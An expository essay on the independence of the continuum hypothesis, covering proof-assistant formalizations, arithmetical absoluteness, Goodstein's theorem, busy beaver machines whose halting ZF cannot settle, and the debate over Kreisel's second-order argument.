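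*A formalization of forcing and the unprovability of the continuum hypothesis* (2019), an earlier Flypitch paper, announced a plan to also formalize Gödel's proof through L. In the completed proof, Han and van Doorn instead made CH true by forcing with countable partial functions. Making CH true was harder than making it false because they had to exclude every size between the whole numbers and the continuum, rather than produce one. Their library for working inside Boolean-valued models grew from 2,723 lines of code to 7,020.

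The Lean theorem states that ZFC neither proves nor refutes CH, without the condition "if ZFC is consistent". It can omit this condition because Lean's logic is stronger than ZFC and proves that ZFC is consistent, as Gunther and colleagues point out. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026) shows that a related type theory with excluded middle proves the consistency of ZF even without a choice principle. The Lean proof therefore gives no reassurance to someone who doubts that ZF is consistent, because it relies on stronger assumptions.

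Gunther and colleagues used another proof assistant, Isabelle, with ZF as the background theory. They built on Lawrence Paulson's earlier formalization of L, which includes a proof that the axiom of choice holds there. Starting from a countable transitive model of ZFC, they proved that it has one extension in which CH is true and another in which it is false. They did not formalize the further step from finite lists of axioms to relative consistency. The current version of their work, *The Independence of the Continuum Hypothesis in Isabelle/ZF* (2026), still assumes a countable transitive model.

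A proof assistant can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that the sentence labelled "CH" in the code expresses the continuum hypothesis. Readers have to check the definitions themselves, which is why Gunther and colleagues regard them as the weakest link. In the Lean proof, CH says that every ordinal is either no larger than ω or at least as large as the power set of ω, a statement short enough to compare with Cantor's conjecture.

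A newer project aims to prove relative consistency without a stronger assumption. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) describes a plan to treat forcing as a translation between theories, so that proving the independence of CH would require assuming only that ZFC is consistent. As of September 2026, the project had used a simplified form of forcing to verify the completeness theorem but had not yet begun work on forcing for set theory.

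## Telling unsettled questions about numbers from unsettled questions about infinite sets

Gödel's and Cohen's constructions change which real numbers exist and which functions exist between infinite sets, but neither adds nor removes a whole number. We can therefore sort independent statements by writing each one out in full and checking what its quantifiers range over. If they range only over whole numbers, the statement is arithmetical, and neither construction can change its truth value. A theory may still leave it open, but only because the axioms are too weak to settle it. CH quantifies over sets of real numbers and the functions between them, so both constructions can affect it.

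The usual wording of a statement can be misleading about which kind of question it is. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is about complex numbers but is equivalent to an arithmetical statement.

### What L and forcing cannot change

L contains every whole number, and addition and multiplication give the same results in L as outside it. So an arithmetical statement is true in L exactly when it is true in the full universe. For the same reason, a model M and its forcing extension M[G] agree on every arithmetical statement.

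Joseph Shoenfield proved in 1961 that this agreement extends to many statements about real numbers. His absoluteness theorem covers statements of the form "for every real number x there is a real number y such that …", where all the remaining quantifiers range over whole numbers. It also covers their negations, which have the form "there is an x such that for every y …". Each of these statements is true in the universe exactly when it is true in L. Since M and M[G] have the same ordinals, they have the same L, so they agree on all these statements.

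The proof turns "there is an x such that for every y …" into the claim that a certain tree in L has an infinite branch. The tree's nodes are finite approximations to x together with finitely many ordinals. If L contains no infinite branch, it contains a labelling of the nodes by ordinals that decrease along every path. The labelling still works outside L, so an infinite branch there would give an infinite decreasing sequence of ordinals. No such sequence exists, so a tree with no infinite branch in L has none outside L either.

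Forcing can change whether a statement with one more alternation of quantifiers is true. For example, "Every real number is constructible" has the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z …". It is true in L, but adding Cohen's real numbers makes it false.

It follows that ZF, ZFC, ZFC with CH and ZFC with the negation of CH all prove the same arithmetical statements. Suppose ZFC with CH proves an arithmetical statement φ. ZF proves that all the axioms used are true in L, so it proves that φ is true in L. Since L has the same whole numbers, ZF proves φ.

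Now suppose the proof of φ uses the negation of CH. The proof uses only finitely many axioms, so ZFC proves that some countable transitive model has a forcing extension in which those axioms are all true. Then φ is true in that extension, which has the ordinary whole numbers, so ZFC proves φ. By the previous argument, ZF does too.

A number theorist can therefore assume the axiom of choice or CH when proving an arithmetical result and know that the result also has a proof without them. If ZF cannot settle an arithmetical question, adding choice, CH or the negation of CH will not settle it either.

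### Axioms that are too weak

The second incompleteness theorem shows that if ZFC is consistent, it does not prove the arithmetical statement Con(ZFC). If ZFC is arithmetically sound, meaning that all its arithmetical theorems are true of the ordinary whole numbers, it does not refute Con(ZFC) either.

Such a statement can look like ordinary mathematics. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* describes a polynomial equation that Merlin Carl and Boris Moroz constructed in 2012. The equation has a solution in whole numbers exactly when the set theory NBG is inconsistent. NBG proves the same statements about sets as ZFC, so if ZFC is consistent, the equation has no solution, but ZFC cannot prove this.

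A theory stronger than ZFC can prove that ZFC is consistent, for example by assuming that an inaccessible cardinal exists. An inaccessible cardinal is an uncountable regular size κ such that 2^λ is less than κ for every smaller size λ. If one exists, the sets built before stage κ by repeatedly taking power sets form a model of ZFC, so ZFC is consistent. Peano arithmetic (PA) consists of Robinson arithmetic together with mathematical induction for every formula of arithmetic. ZFC similarly proves that PA is consistent, because it proves that the set of whole numbers is a model of PA.

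Logicians compare theories by consistency strength. A theory S is at least as strong as T if a weak theory of arithmetic proves that if S is consistent, then so is T. PA is weaker than ZFC, and ZFC is weaker than ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal. ZF, ZFC, ZFC with CH and ZFC with the negation of CH all have the same consistency strength.

Choosing between Con(ZFC) and its negation is therefore very different from choosing between CH and its negation. If ZFC is consistent, ZFC with ¬Con(ZFC) is also consistent, but it proves something false about whole numbers. Aaronson (2018), in *Incompleteness ex machina*, argues that axioms must at least be arithmetically sound, even for people who believe that CH has no answer. If the axioms imply that a program halts, the program must halt when run.

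### Goodstein's theorem and Paris-Harrington

Some statements that PA cannot prove do not mention proofs or consistency. In 1944 Reuben Goodstein studied sequences that start with any whole number. The number is written in base 2, with its exponents also in base 2, so that 35 becomes 2^(2^2 + 1) + 2 + 1. Replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. That term is written in base 3 in the same way, then replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the term after it, and so on.

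Starting from 3, the Goodstein sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109 and keeps growing for a very long time. Goodstein's theorem states that every such sequence reaches 0, though starting from 4 the number of steps this takes has more than 121 million digits.

The proof replaces the base with the infinite ordinal ω at every step. The sequence from 4 then gives:

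- 4 = 2^2 becomes ω^ω.
- 26 = 2·3^2 + 2·3 + 2 becomes ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 2.
- 41 = 2·4^2 + 2·4 + 1 becomes ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 1.
- 60 = 2·5^2 + 2·5 becomes ω^2·2 + ω·2.
- 83 = 2·6^2 + 6 + 5 becomes ω^2·2 + ω + 5.

Changing the base leaves the ordinal the same, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller, so the ordinals decrease at every step. No decreasing sequence of ordinals is infinite, so the original sequence must reach 0.

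ZFC can carry out this argument, but PA cannot. The ordinals involved lie below ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Gerhard Gentzen showed in 1936 that elementary reasoning, together with the principle that decreasing sequences of ordinals below ε₀ end, proves the consistency of PA. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA does not prove Goodstein's theorem. PA does prove the theorem for each particular starting number, because the complete list of steps down to 0 is a proof.

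Paris and Leo Harrington found an earlier example in 1977, a variant of the finite Ramsey theorem. A simple case of the Ramsey theorem is that any six people include three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. In general, for any n, k and m there is an N such that, however one colours the n-element subsets of {1, …, N} with k colours, some set H of at least m of these numbers has all its n-element subsets in one colour. PA proves this. Paris and Harrington added the requirement that the number of elements in H be at least as large as the smallest element of H. ZFC proves the strengthened theorem from a version for infinite sets, but PA does not prove it.

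In both examples, the theorem implies that a computable function has a value for every input, and the function grows faster than any function for which PA can prove this. FrenzyMath's *A Formalization at Large* (2026) describes a newer case, the Laver function. Five short lines of code define it. Its first four values are 0, 1, 2 and 4, but the fifth is too large for any computer to store. Renrui Qi proved, assuming I3, one of the strongest known large cardinal axioms, that PA cannot prove that the function has a value for every input. The FrenzyMath team checked and repaired Qi's proof in Lean.

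### Models in which ZFC is inconsistent

If ZFC is consistent, ZFC with ¬Con(ZFC) has a model N. Some element p of N satisfies the formula for "p encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from ZFC". This p is a non-standard number, greater than every ordinary number.

Every non-standard number in N has a next number and a previous one, so the non-standard numbers form blocks, each ordered like the integers. There is another block between any two blocks, and there is no first or last block.

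The "proof" that p encodes has a non-standard number of lines, so someone reading backwards from 0 = 1, one line at a time, would never reach the first line. For each finite list of its axioms, ZFC proves that the list is consistent, so N contains no contradiction from the first k axioms for any ordinary number k. The proof must therefore also use an axiom that exists only in N, which is an instance of Separation or Replacement for a formula of non-standard length.

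Forcing leaves the whole numbers unchanged, so it cannot turn a transitive model into one with non-standard whole numbers. No set of first-order axioms true of the ordinary whole numbers rules out non-standard elements, although second-order axioms can.

### Programs that never halt

If a theory that contains Robinson arithmetic does not settle whether a certain program halts, then the program never halts. If it halted after, say, a million steps, Robinson arithmetic could prove this step by step, and the question would not be independent of the theory. The argument does not require the theory to be sound.

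So if "this program never halts" is independent of such a theory, that statement is true. But we can't infer from the independence of CH whether CH is true.

For the same reason, one cannot prove outright that a statement of this kind is independent of ZFC without also proving the statement. Aaronson points out that a conditional result is still possible. If someone proved such a statement equivalent to Con(ZFC), ZFC could not prove it unless ZFC were inconsistent. The statement would, however, be provable in ZFC with a suitable large cardinal axiom added.

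The Riemann hypothesis has this form. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) states it for general readers as the claim that the number of primes up to n differs from a simple estimate by at most about the square root of n, up to logarithmic factors. Jeffrey Lagarias found an equivalent statement that is easier to test. Let H be the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The hypothesis is true exactly when, for every n, the divisors of n add up to at most H + e^H · ln H. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the bound is about 28.32.

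A program can test this inequality for n = 1, 2, 3, … and halt at the first failure, so the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when the program never halts. Aaronson's *Three announcements* describes a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, that runs such a test with 744 internal states. Yuri Matiyasevich, Stefan O'Rear and Aaronson built it in 2016.

That machine never halts, because the Riemann hypothesis now has a proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found it with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the proof and the formal statement, after several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

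Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of them is a form of the axiom of choice. If ZFC proves the hypothesis, so does ZF, because the hypothesis is equivalent to an arithmetical statement. But Lean's logic is stronger than ZFC, so a Lean proof does not automatically give a proof in ZFC.

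### Why P versus NP is different

Aaronson regards P versus NP as the leading open problem after the Riemann hypothesis. The question is whether every problem whose solutions a program can check quickly also has a program that solves it quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps is at most some polynomial in the length of the input. It is enough to answer the question for one problem, satisfiability, which is to decide whether a formula built from variables with "and", "or" and "not" is true for some choice of truth values for its variables.

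P = NP means that there are a program and a number k such that, for every formula, the program answers correctly within n^k + k steps, where n is the formula's length. P ≠ NP means that for every program and every k, there is a formula on which the program answers incorrectly or takes more than n^k + k steps.

P = NP and P ≠ NP are both arithmetical statements, so assuming choice or CH cannot help to settle the question. But neither has the form "this program never halts". Checking formulas one by one can show that a program fails, but no finite number of checks can show that it works on every formula, as refuting P ≠ NP would require. Showing that one program fails doesn't refute P = NP either, because another program might work.

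If P versus NP turned out to be independent of ZFC, either answer could therefore still be true. If P = NP, some program would solve every formula fast enough, but ZFC could not prove that it does. If P ≠ NP, ZFC could prove for each program and each k that the program fails, by checking a formula on which it fails, but could not prove that every program fails for every k. Similarly, PA can prove each instance of Goodstein's theorem but not the theorem itself.

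### A machine that searches for a contradiction

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. At each step, its state and the symbol in the current cell determine whether it halts or, if not, what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a machine with n states and the symbols 0 and 1 can take before halting, starting from a tape of zeros.

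BB(4) is 107 and BB(5) is 47,176,870. An international team finished proving the second value in 2024, using the proof assistant Rocq. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate nearly all of that proof to Lean in July 2026, and the last two machines were added that month.

BB(6) is unknown, and BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives a lower bound far too large to write in ordinary decimal notation. Finding its value requires determining whether a six-state machine called Antihydra halts. Antihydra in effect starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down. It halts if, at any point, the sequence so far has more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Nobody expects this to happen, but no one has proved that it never does.

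For larger n, the axioms themselves are an obstacle. One can build a machine that works through all proofs in ZF and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. It runs forever exactly when ZF is consistent. Aaronson explains in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* why ZF, if consistent, cannot determine BB(n), where n is the number of states in this machine. Suppose ZF proves "BB(n) = k" for some particular number k. ZF can also verify that the machine is still running after k steps. Together these prove in ZF that the machine never halts, and therefore that ZF is consistent, which a consistent ZF cannot prove. ZF does prove that BB(n) has some value, but not which number it is.

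A straightforward design would have millions of states, and since 2016 enthusiasts have competed to build smaller ones. Yedidia and Aaronson, in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, described the first explicit example. These are the main records listed by BusyBeaverWiki:

| States | Date | Discoverer | AI systems credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | none |
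| 1,919 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | none |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel | none |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | none |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade | none |
| 335 | October 11, 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | none |
| 254 | October 13, 2026 | Mira | ChatGPT for the discovery, Claude for the formal proof |
| 230 | October 19, 2026 | Elliot Glazer | ChatGPT for the discovery, GPT and Claude for the formal proof |
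| 215 | October 21, 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Claude for the formal proof |

The first machine tests a combinatorial statement by Harvey Friedman, who has not published his proof that the statement is independent. O'Rear's machines instead search directly for a contradiction. Riebel, then an undergraduate, wrote the first careful account of O'Rear's 748-state machine and removed three states, as Aaronson recounts in *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on*.

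The machines can search for a contradiction in any convenient theory that is consistent exactly when ZF is. The busy beaver researchers Ligocki and House explain that O'Rear's, Riebel's and Wade's machines search ZF without the Foundation axiom. Any contradiction in ZF would translate into one in this smaller theory. The translation restricts all quantifiers to sets built from the empty set by repeatedly taking power sets, where Foundation holds. Gödel's translation into L likewise turns any contradiction in ZF with choice into one in ZF. According to theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon, Glazer's machine uses a theory that appears to have only one axiom schema.

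The programs are intricate, and a small bug could invalidate a record. Ligocki knew of no formal verification for any machine with 432 or more states. The machines with 254, 230 and 215 states have formal proofs in Rocq.

As of early November 2026, 215 was the smallest number on the list. theHigherGeometer (2026) reported that on November 16 a contributor used GPT-6 Astra to find a 192-state machine that halts if and only if New Foundations, a different set theory, is inconsistent. This does not improve the record for ZF, because New Foundations has lower consistency strength and ZF can prove that the machine never halts.

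If ZF is consistent, it therefore cannot prove the value of BB(215). It can prove the value of BB(5), because the Rocq proof uses nothing beyond ZF. The smallest n for which ZF cannot prove the value of BB(n) is therefore between 6 and 215, inclusive. It is the same for ZFC, because adding the axiom of choice doesn't change which arithmetical statements can be proved. In 2020 Aaronson conjectured that this n is at most 20. After others found much larger lower bounds for BB(6), he suggested that it might be as low as 7, 8 or 9.

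### What knowing BB(215) would prove

Let b be the true value of BB(215). BusyBeaverWiki credits Oscar Cunningham with observing that PA with the extra axiom "BB(215) = b" proves that ZF is consistent. PA can verify that the 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF has not halted after b steps. By the new axiom, any 215-state machine that runs longer than b steps runs forever, so this machine never finds a contradiction.

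The same axiom would settle whether any other machine with at most 215 states halts, including Antihydra and the machine for New Foundations. Knowing the value of BB(493) would also establish the consistency of ZFC plus a large cardinal axiom, because Matthew House has built a 493-state machine that searches that theory for a contradiction. Knowing the value of BB(744) would settle the Riemann hypothesis.

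Nobody could use these numbers in practice, since even BB(6) is too large to write out. Aaronson notes that every fixed system of axioms has a largest n for which it can prove the value of BB(n), though a stronger system may prove more values. One can keep adding axioms for ever larger ordinals, but describing those ordinals by Turing machines can amount to writing the busy beaver values into the axioms. Adding Con(T) to a theory T also makes it stronger, but accepting Con(T) as true requires some reason to trust T.

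Adding every true statement of arithmetic to ZFC would not settle CH. If the resulting theory has a model, one forcing extension of that model makes CH true and another makes it false, and neither changes the truth value of any arithmetical statement.

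## Stating the question in second-order logic

ZFC is a first-order theory, and first-order axioms never rule out countable models, which forcing can enlarge with new real numbers. In the 1960s the logician Georg Kreisel argued that the independence of CH is due to this choice of logic. With Separation and Replacement written in full second-order logic, CH has the same truth value in every model of the axioms. In *On the methodology of informal rigour*, Dean and Kurokawa (2021) find the argument in at least four of Kreisel's texts. The best known is an expanded version of a lecture he gave in London in July 1965.

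The mathematics is not in dispute. The disagreement is over whether it shows that CH has an answer, or assumes this from the start.

### Quantifying over every subset

A second-order language has variables x, y, … for objects, as a first-order language does. It also has variables X, Y, … for sets of objects, and others for relations and functions, and its quantifiers apply to all of them. "X(y)" means that y belongs to X. In full semantics, "for all X" ranges over every subset of the domain, whether or not any formula defines it.

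Peano arithmetic has a separate induction axiom for each formula. Second-order arithmetic has a single one:

∀X ((X(0) ∧ ∀y (X(y) → X(y + 1))) → ∀y X(y))

Two further axioms state that 0 is not the successor of any number and that different numbers have different successors. Richard Dedekind showed in 1888 that such axioms have only one model up to isomorphism. Weston gives a short proof in *The Continuum Hypothesis: Independence and Truth-Value* (1974). In any full model, let A be the set of objects reachable from its 0 by taking successors finitely many times. A contains 0 and the successor of each of its members. Since A is a subset of the domain, the induction axiom applies to it, so A is the whole domain. The other two axioms ensure that taking successors never leads back to an earlier object. The model is therefore a copy of 0, 1, 2, …, and any two full models match step by step.

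In a non-standard model of Peano arithmetic, the set of ordinary numbers contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, but it is not the whole domain. First-order induction does not exclude such a model, because no formula defines this set in the model.

Logicians call a theory categorical if all its models are isomorphic. A categorical theory semantically implies either φ or ¬φ for every sentence φ of its language, meaning one of the two is true in all its models. Second-order arithmetic can define addition and multiplication from the successor function, so it semantically implies every true arithmetical statement. But Gödel's completeness theorem fails for full second-order logic, so a theory need not prove everything it semantically implies.

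Second-order axioms also characterise the real numbers. They are the usual rules for adding, multiplying and ordering numbers, plus the statement that every non-empty set of numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound. All full models of these axioms are isomorphic to the real line, whereas the first-order theory of the real numbers has countable models.

### Zermelo's theorem and Kreisel's argument

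In 1930 Ernst Zermelo studied the models of set theory with second-order axioms. In this version, Separation is a single axiom, which states that for any set a and any collection X, there is a set of exactly those elements of a that belong to X. Replacement likewise becomes one axiom about all functions. Second-order ZFC therefore has finitely many axioms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019).

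Zermelo's theorem describes its models in terms of stages V_α, one for each ordinal α. V₀ is empty, each next stage is the power set of the one before, and a limit stage is the union of all earlier stages. Unlike the stages of L, these contain every subset at each step, including those that no formula defines. The full models of second-order ZFC are, up to isomorphism, exactly the stages V_κ for which κ is an inaccessible cardinal. In outline, the proof that every model has this form is as follows:

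1. A model cannot contain an infinite sequence of sets in which each is a member of the one before. Second-order Replacement would collect the terms of the sequence into a set, which would violate Foundation.
2. The model is therefore isomorphic to a transitive set M, in which membership is real membership.
3. By second-order Separation, M contains every subset of each of its elements. Its power sets are therefore the real ones, and M is V_κ for some κ.
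4. If κ were the limit of fewer than κ smaller ordinals, second-order Replacement would collect them into a set in M, and M would contain an ordinal as large as κ. So κ is regular. Since M also contains real power sets and an infinite set, κ is inaccessible.

For any two models, one is therefore isomorphic to an initial part of the other. Logicians call this quasi-categoricity. The models can have different heights, but they contain the same sets up to the height of the shorter one.

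CH concerns only sets that appear within a few stages after ω. Every model of second-order ZFC contains all of these sets, so CH is true in all of the models or in none. Kreisel concluded that second-order ZFC semantically implies either CH or its negation.

Full second-order ZFC leaves some other independent statements open. If there are at least two inaccessible cardinals, it does not settle whether one exists. The smallest, κ, gives a model V_κ that contains no inaccessible cardinal, while the next gives a model that contains κ. Similarly, Replacement fails in V_(ω+ω) but the other axioms hold there, so they do not semantically imply Replacement.

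The argument has a technical gap. If there are no inaccessible cardinals, no set is a full model of second-order ZFC, so the theory vacuously semantically implies both CH and its negation. The second-order axioms for the real numbers avoid this problem, because ZFC proves that they have a model. Väänänen, in *Second order logic and set theory*, points out that one can express CH as a second-order sentence about the real numbers, so these axioms semantically imply either CH or its negation.

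### Why this gives no way to find the answer

Kreisel's argument starts from "CH or not CH" and shows that whichever is true holds in every model, but it doesn't show which one is true. In *Second Order Logic or Set Theory?*, Väänänen (2012) distinguishes knowing that a sentence has a truth value from knowing what that value is, and argues that mathematicians need a proof to know the value.

No proof procedure can derive everything that second-order axioms semantically imply. Let θ be a sentence that combines the axioms of second-order arithmetic with the definitions of addition and multiplication. An arithmetical statement φ is true of the ordinary whole numbers exactly when θ → φ is valid, meaning true in every full interpretation. Suppose an algorithm could list all the valid second-order sentences. For each φ, the list would eventually include θ → φ or θ → ¬φ, so the algorithm would identify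 every arithmetical truth, which Gödel's first theorem rules out.

A second-order theory can also be free of contradictions without having a full model. One example is second-order arithmetic with a new name c and the added axioms "c is not 0", "c is not 1", "c is not 2" and so on. Any proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, and some ordinary number satisfies all of those, so no proof leads to a contradiction. But the whole theory has no full model, because c would have to be a non-standard number.

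David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann set out a sound proof system for second-order logic. It extends the first-order rules with forms of the axiom of choice and the Comprehension axioms, which state that for each formula there is a set of exactly the objects satisfying it. Weston showed that this system does not help settle CH. If one reads "X(y)" as "y is a member of the class X", second-order set theory proves essentially the same sentences as a first-order theory of sets and classes. Leslie Tharp and Robert Solovay had already proved that CH is independent of that theory.

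Weston adds that no other acceptable system of rules would settle CH either, though this depends on what counts as acceptable. If CH is true, a system with CH as an extra axiom is sound and proves it, and the same holds for its negation if CH is false. But we would need to know whether CH is true to tell which system is sound.

### Henkin semantics

In 1950 Leon Henkin restored completeness by allowing more interpretations. A Henkin model consists of a domain and a collection of subsets, relations and functions on it, and the second-order quantifiers range only over this collection. The collection must satisfy the Comprehension and choice axioms, but it may omit some subsets, relations and functions. If it omits none, the model is called full. Henkin proved that a second-order sentence is provable from given axioms exactly when it is true in every Henkin model of those axioms.

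With Henkin semantics, second-order logic behaves like first-order logic with separate sorts of variables for objects, sets, relations and functions. The Löwenheim-Skolem theorem applies again, so the axioms for the real numbers have countable models. Dedekind's proof no longer works, because the sets that the variables range over may not include the set A to which he applied induction. A reasoning program that follows the usual second-order rules derives the same theorems whichever semantics its designers have in mind.

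Adding an axiom cannot force models to be full either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no second-order sentence is true in exactly the full models. For example, the sentence "for every X there is a Y with the same members" is true in every Henkin model, full or not, because both quantifiers range over the same collection.

The independence proofs from set theory now carry over. Väänänen takes the real numbers of L, with the subsets, relations and functions on them that belong to L. This is a Henkin model of the axioms for the real numbers, and CH is true in this model because CH is true in L. He then uses forcing to obtain a Boolean-valued Henkin model in which CH is false. The second-order axioms for the real numbers therefore prove neither CH nor its negation.

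Väänänen calls a sentence a weak consequence of some axioms if it is true in all their full models and a strong consequence if it is true in all their Henkin models. Almost every consequence that mathematicians use outside set theory is strong, so it has a proof. Either CH or its negation is a weak consequence of the axioms for the real numbers, but neither is a strong one.

### Does "all subsets" have a fixed meaning?

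Zermelo's theorem is a theorem of set theory, and its proof relies on a background notion of "all subsets". Critics of Kreisel argue that this notion may be no more definite than CH. *Non-mathematical Content by Mathematical Means* recounts an objection that Weston published in 1976. Suppose two mathematicians mean different things by "all subsets", and CH is true on one meaning and false on the other. Each could prove Zermelo's theorem and correctly conclude that all full models agree about CH. But each would mean the models that are full by their own standard, and CH would be true in one mathematician's full models and false in the other's.

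In his thesis, Weston had also offered a simpler argument for Kreisel's conclusion. If the words "set" and "member" have a single intended interpretation, there is a definite structure containing all the sets that CH concerns, and CH is either true or false in it. This argument does not need second-order logic. Since Kreisel's version also requires a single interpretation, Weston called its use of second-order logic "mathematical obfuscation of a philosophical triviality". He did not doubt the conclusion, and he thought it very implausible that the part of the universe relevant to CH has more than one interpretation, but he wanted to defend that view directly.

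Forcing shows how second-order validity depends on the background set theory. There is a second-order sentence σ, using only logical symbols, that has a full model exactly when CH is true. It states that the domain consists of a copy of the whole numbers and one further object for each set of them, and that every subset of the domain is either no larger than the copy of the whole numbers or as large as the domain. If CH is true in a countable transitive model M and false in a forcing extension M[G], then "σ has a full model" is true in M and false in M[G]. The sentence stating that if the domain has this form, then each of its subsets has one of these two sizes, is valid exactly when CH is true. Forcing can therefore change which second-order sentences are valid. It cannot change which first-order sentences are valid, because a first-order sentence is valid exactly when it has a proof, and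 whether a proof exists is an arithmetical question.

The philosopher W. V. Quine called second-order logic "set theory in sheep's clothing". In *Strong logics of first and second order*, Koellner (2010) assumes very strong large cardinal axioms and compares full second-order logic with the strongest second-order logic whose valid sentences forcing cannot change. He argues that the comparison favours Quine. However, second-order logic assumes much less than set theory about how many objects exist. Its axioms are true in a domain with a single object, so they do not prove that there are two.

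Defenders of Kreisel's conclusion reply that "all subsets" has a determinate meaning, even though no proof system captures it. Daniel Isaacson concludes from the second-order results that "there is only one set theory of the continuum", while leaving open whether CH is true in it. Defenders can also say that an interpretation that omits some subsets is not about all subsets, so Henkin models don't count against their view. But someone working in M[G] can make the same objection to M, and someone working in a further forcing extension can make it to M[G]. The reply helps only if there is a largest collection of subsets, which the critics question.

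*Non-mathematical Content by Mathematical Means* examines two other defences. The first treats the background set theory as having no alternative interpretations. But if that is acceptable, one could say the same of ordinary set theory and leave out the second-order argument. The second applies Kreisel's argument to the background theory as well, then to that theory's own background, and so on. This ensures that all the interpretations in one series agree about CH, but those in a separate series could agree on the opposite answer.

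### Internal categoricity

Väänänen defends a form of categoricity that does not depend on full semantics. Suppose a structure contains two copies of the whole numbers, with zeros 0 and 0′ and successor functions S and S′, and both satisfy the second-order induction axiom. The usual proof system then proves that the copies are isomorphic:

1. Comprehension provides a relation F that holds between x and y exactly when (x, y) belongs to every relation R that contains (0, 0′) and, for each pair (u, v) it contains, also contains (S(u), S′(v)).
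2. Induction in the first copy shows that F relates each of its numbers to exactly one number in the second.
3. Induction in the second copy shows that F also works in the other direction, so F is an isomorphism.

Since this is a formal proof, its conclusion is true in every Henkin model, full or not. Väänänen and Tong Wang call such axioms internally categorical, and in 2015 they showed that the standard second-order axioms for the real numbers are also internally categorical.

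First-order set theory has a similar theorem. Väänänen considers ZFC with two membership relations, ∈₁ and ∈₂. Each satisfies all the axioms, and the formulas in Separation and Replacement may use both. This theory proves that the sets under ∈₁ are isomorphic to the sets under ∈₂, so it also proves that CH is true for one relation exactly when it is true for the other. If two mathematicians can combine their languages in this way and apply their axioms to every formula in the combined language, they cannot disagree about CH unless one of them makes a mistake.

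The theorem applies only to notions of set that can be combined, and some cannot. Suppose one person's sets are those of M and another's are those of M[G], where r is one of the new real numbers. For the first person's Separation axioms to cover the combined language, M would have to contain the set of whole numbers that belong to r in M[G]. That set is r itself, which M lacks, so the two notions cannot be combined.

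The combined theory does not settle CH either. Any model of ZFC becomes a model of the combined theory if ∈₁ and ∈₂ are the same relation, so CH can still be true in some models and false in others. Väänänen says that ordinary categoricity requires an additional informal idea, that the language is already rich enough to refer to whatever exists.

### What the dispute means for the whole numbers

Even people who doubt that "all subsets" has a definite meaning usually think that "whole number" has one, and second-order induction seems to express what they mean. In some non-standard models of Peano arithmetic, a program that searches for a contradiction in the Peano axioms halts. Yet nobody who trusts the axioms expects the program to halt on a real computer. One explanation is that we take the steps of a computation to be counted by the numbers that second-order induction describes.

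First-order set theory also supports the expectation that a search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will run forever, because ZF proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But anyone who trusts ZF expects the same of a search for a contradiction in ZF. To support that expectation they need a stronger theory, and the same problem then arises for the stronger theory. A defender of second-order logic can reply that all these expectations seem to rest on one idea of finiteness.

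Kreisel argued that people accept every induction axiom of Peano arithmetic because they believe that induction works for all properties, not because they have considered each formula separately. Weston grants this, but replies that a first-order theory with variables for sets can also state induction as a single axiom.

A critic of second-order arithmetic can ask what it means to believe a theory when no procedure can derive all its consequences. Under full semantics, anyone who accepts the theory's three axioms is committed to the correct answer about whether each program halts, including the 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF. The consequences of a first-order theory can also be hard to find, but each one has a finite proof that a long enough search would reach. A supporter of full semantics can answer that the axioms describe the whole numbers without providing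 a way to discover every fact about them.

Another objection is that Dedekind's theorem explains numbers in terms of sets. Its proof uses a substantial amount of set theory, so anyone who relies on it to say what the numbers are takes sets for granted. People studied numbers for thousands of years before they had a theory of sets, and it is not obvious why sets are the better starting point. Second-order induction can still help two people find out whether they mean the same thing by "number". If one of them shows that 0 has some property and that the property always passes to the next number, the other cannot accept this and maintain that some later number lacks it. Using induction this way requires only that they apply it to each other's vocabulary, as in internal categoricity.

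### ω-logic

Someone who considers "whole number" definite but has doubts about "all subsets" can use ω-logic, which lies between first-order and full second-order logic. It keeps first-order quantifiers but allows only models whose whole numbers are the ordinary ones. (W. Hugh Woodin's Ω-logic, written with a capital letter, is a different system.)

The corresponding rule of proof, the ω-rule, derives "φ(n) for every whole number n" from the infinitely many premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. Peano arithmetic proves each instance of Goodstein's theorem, so one application of the ω-rule gives the theorem itself. If ZFC is consistent, Robinson arithmetic proves, for each number n, that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, and the ω-rule then gives Con(ZFC).

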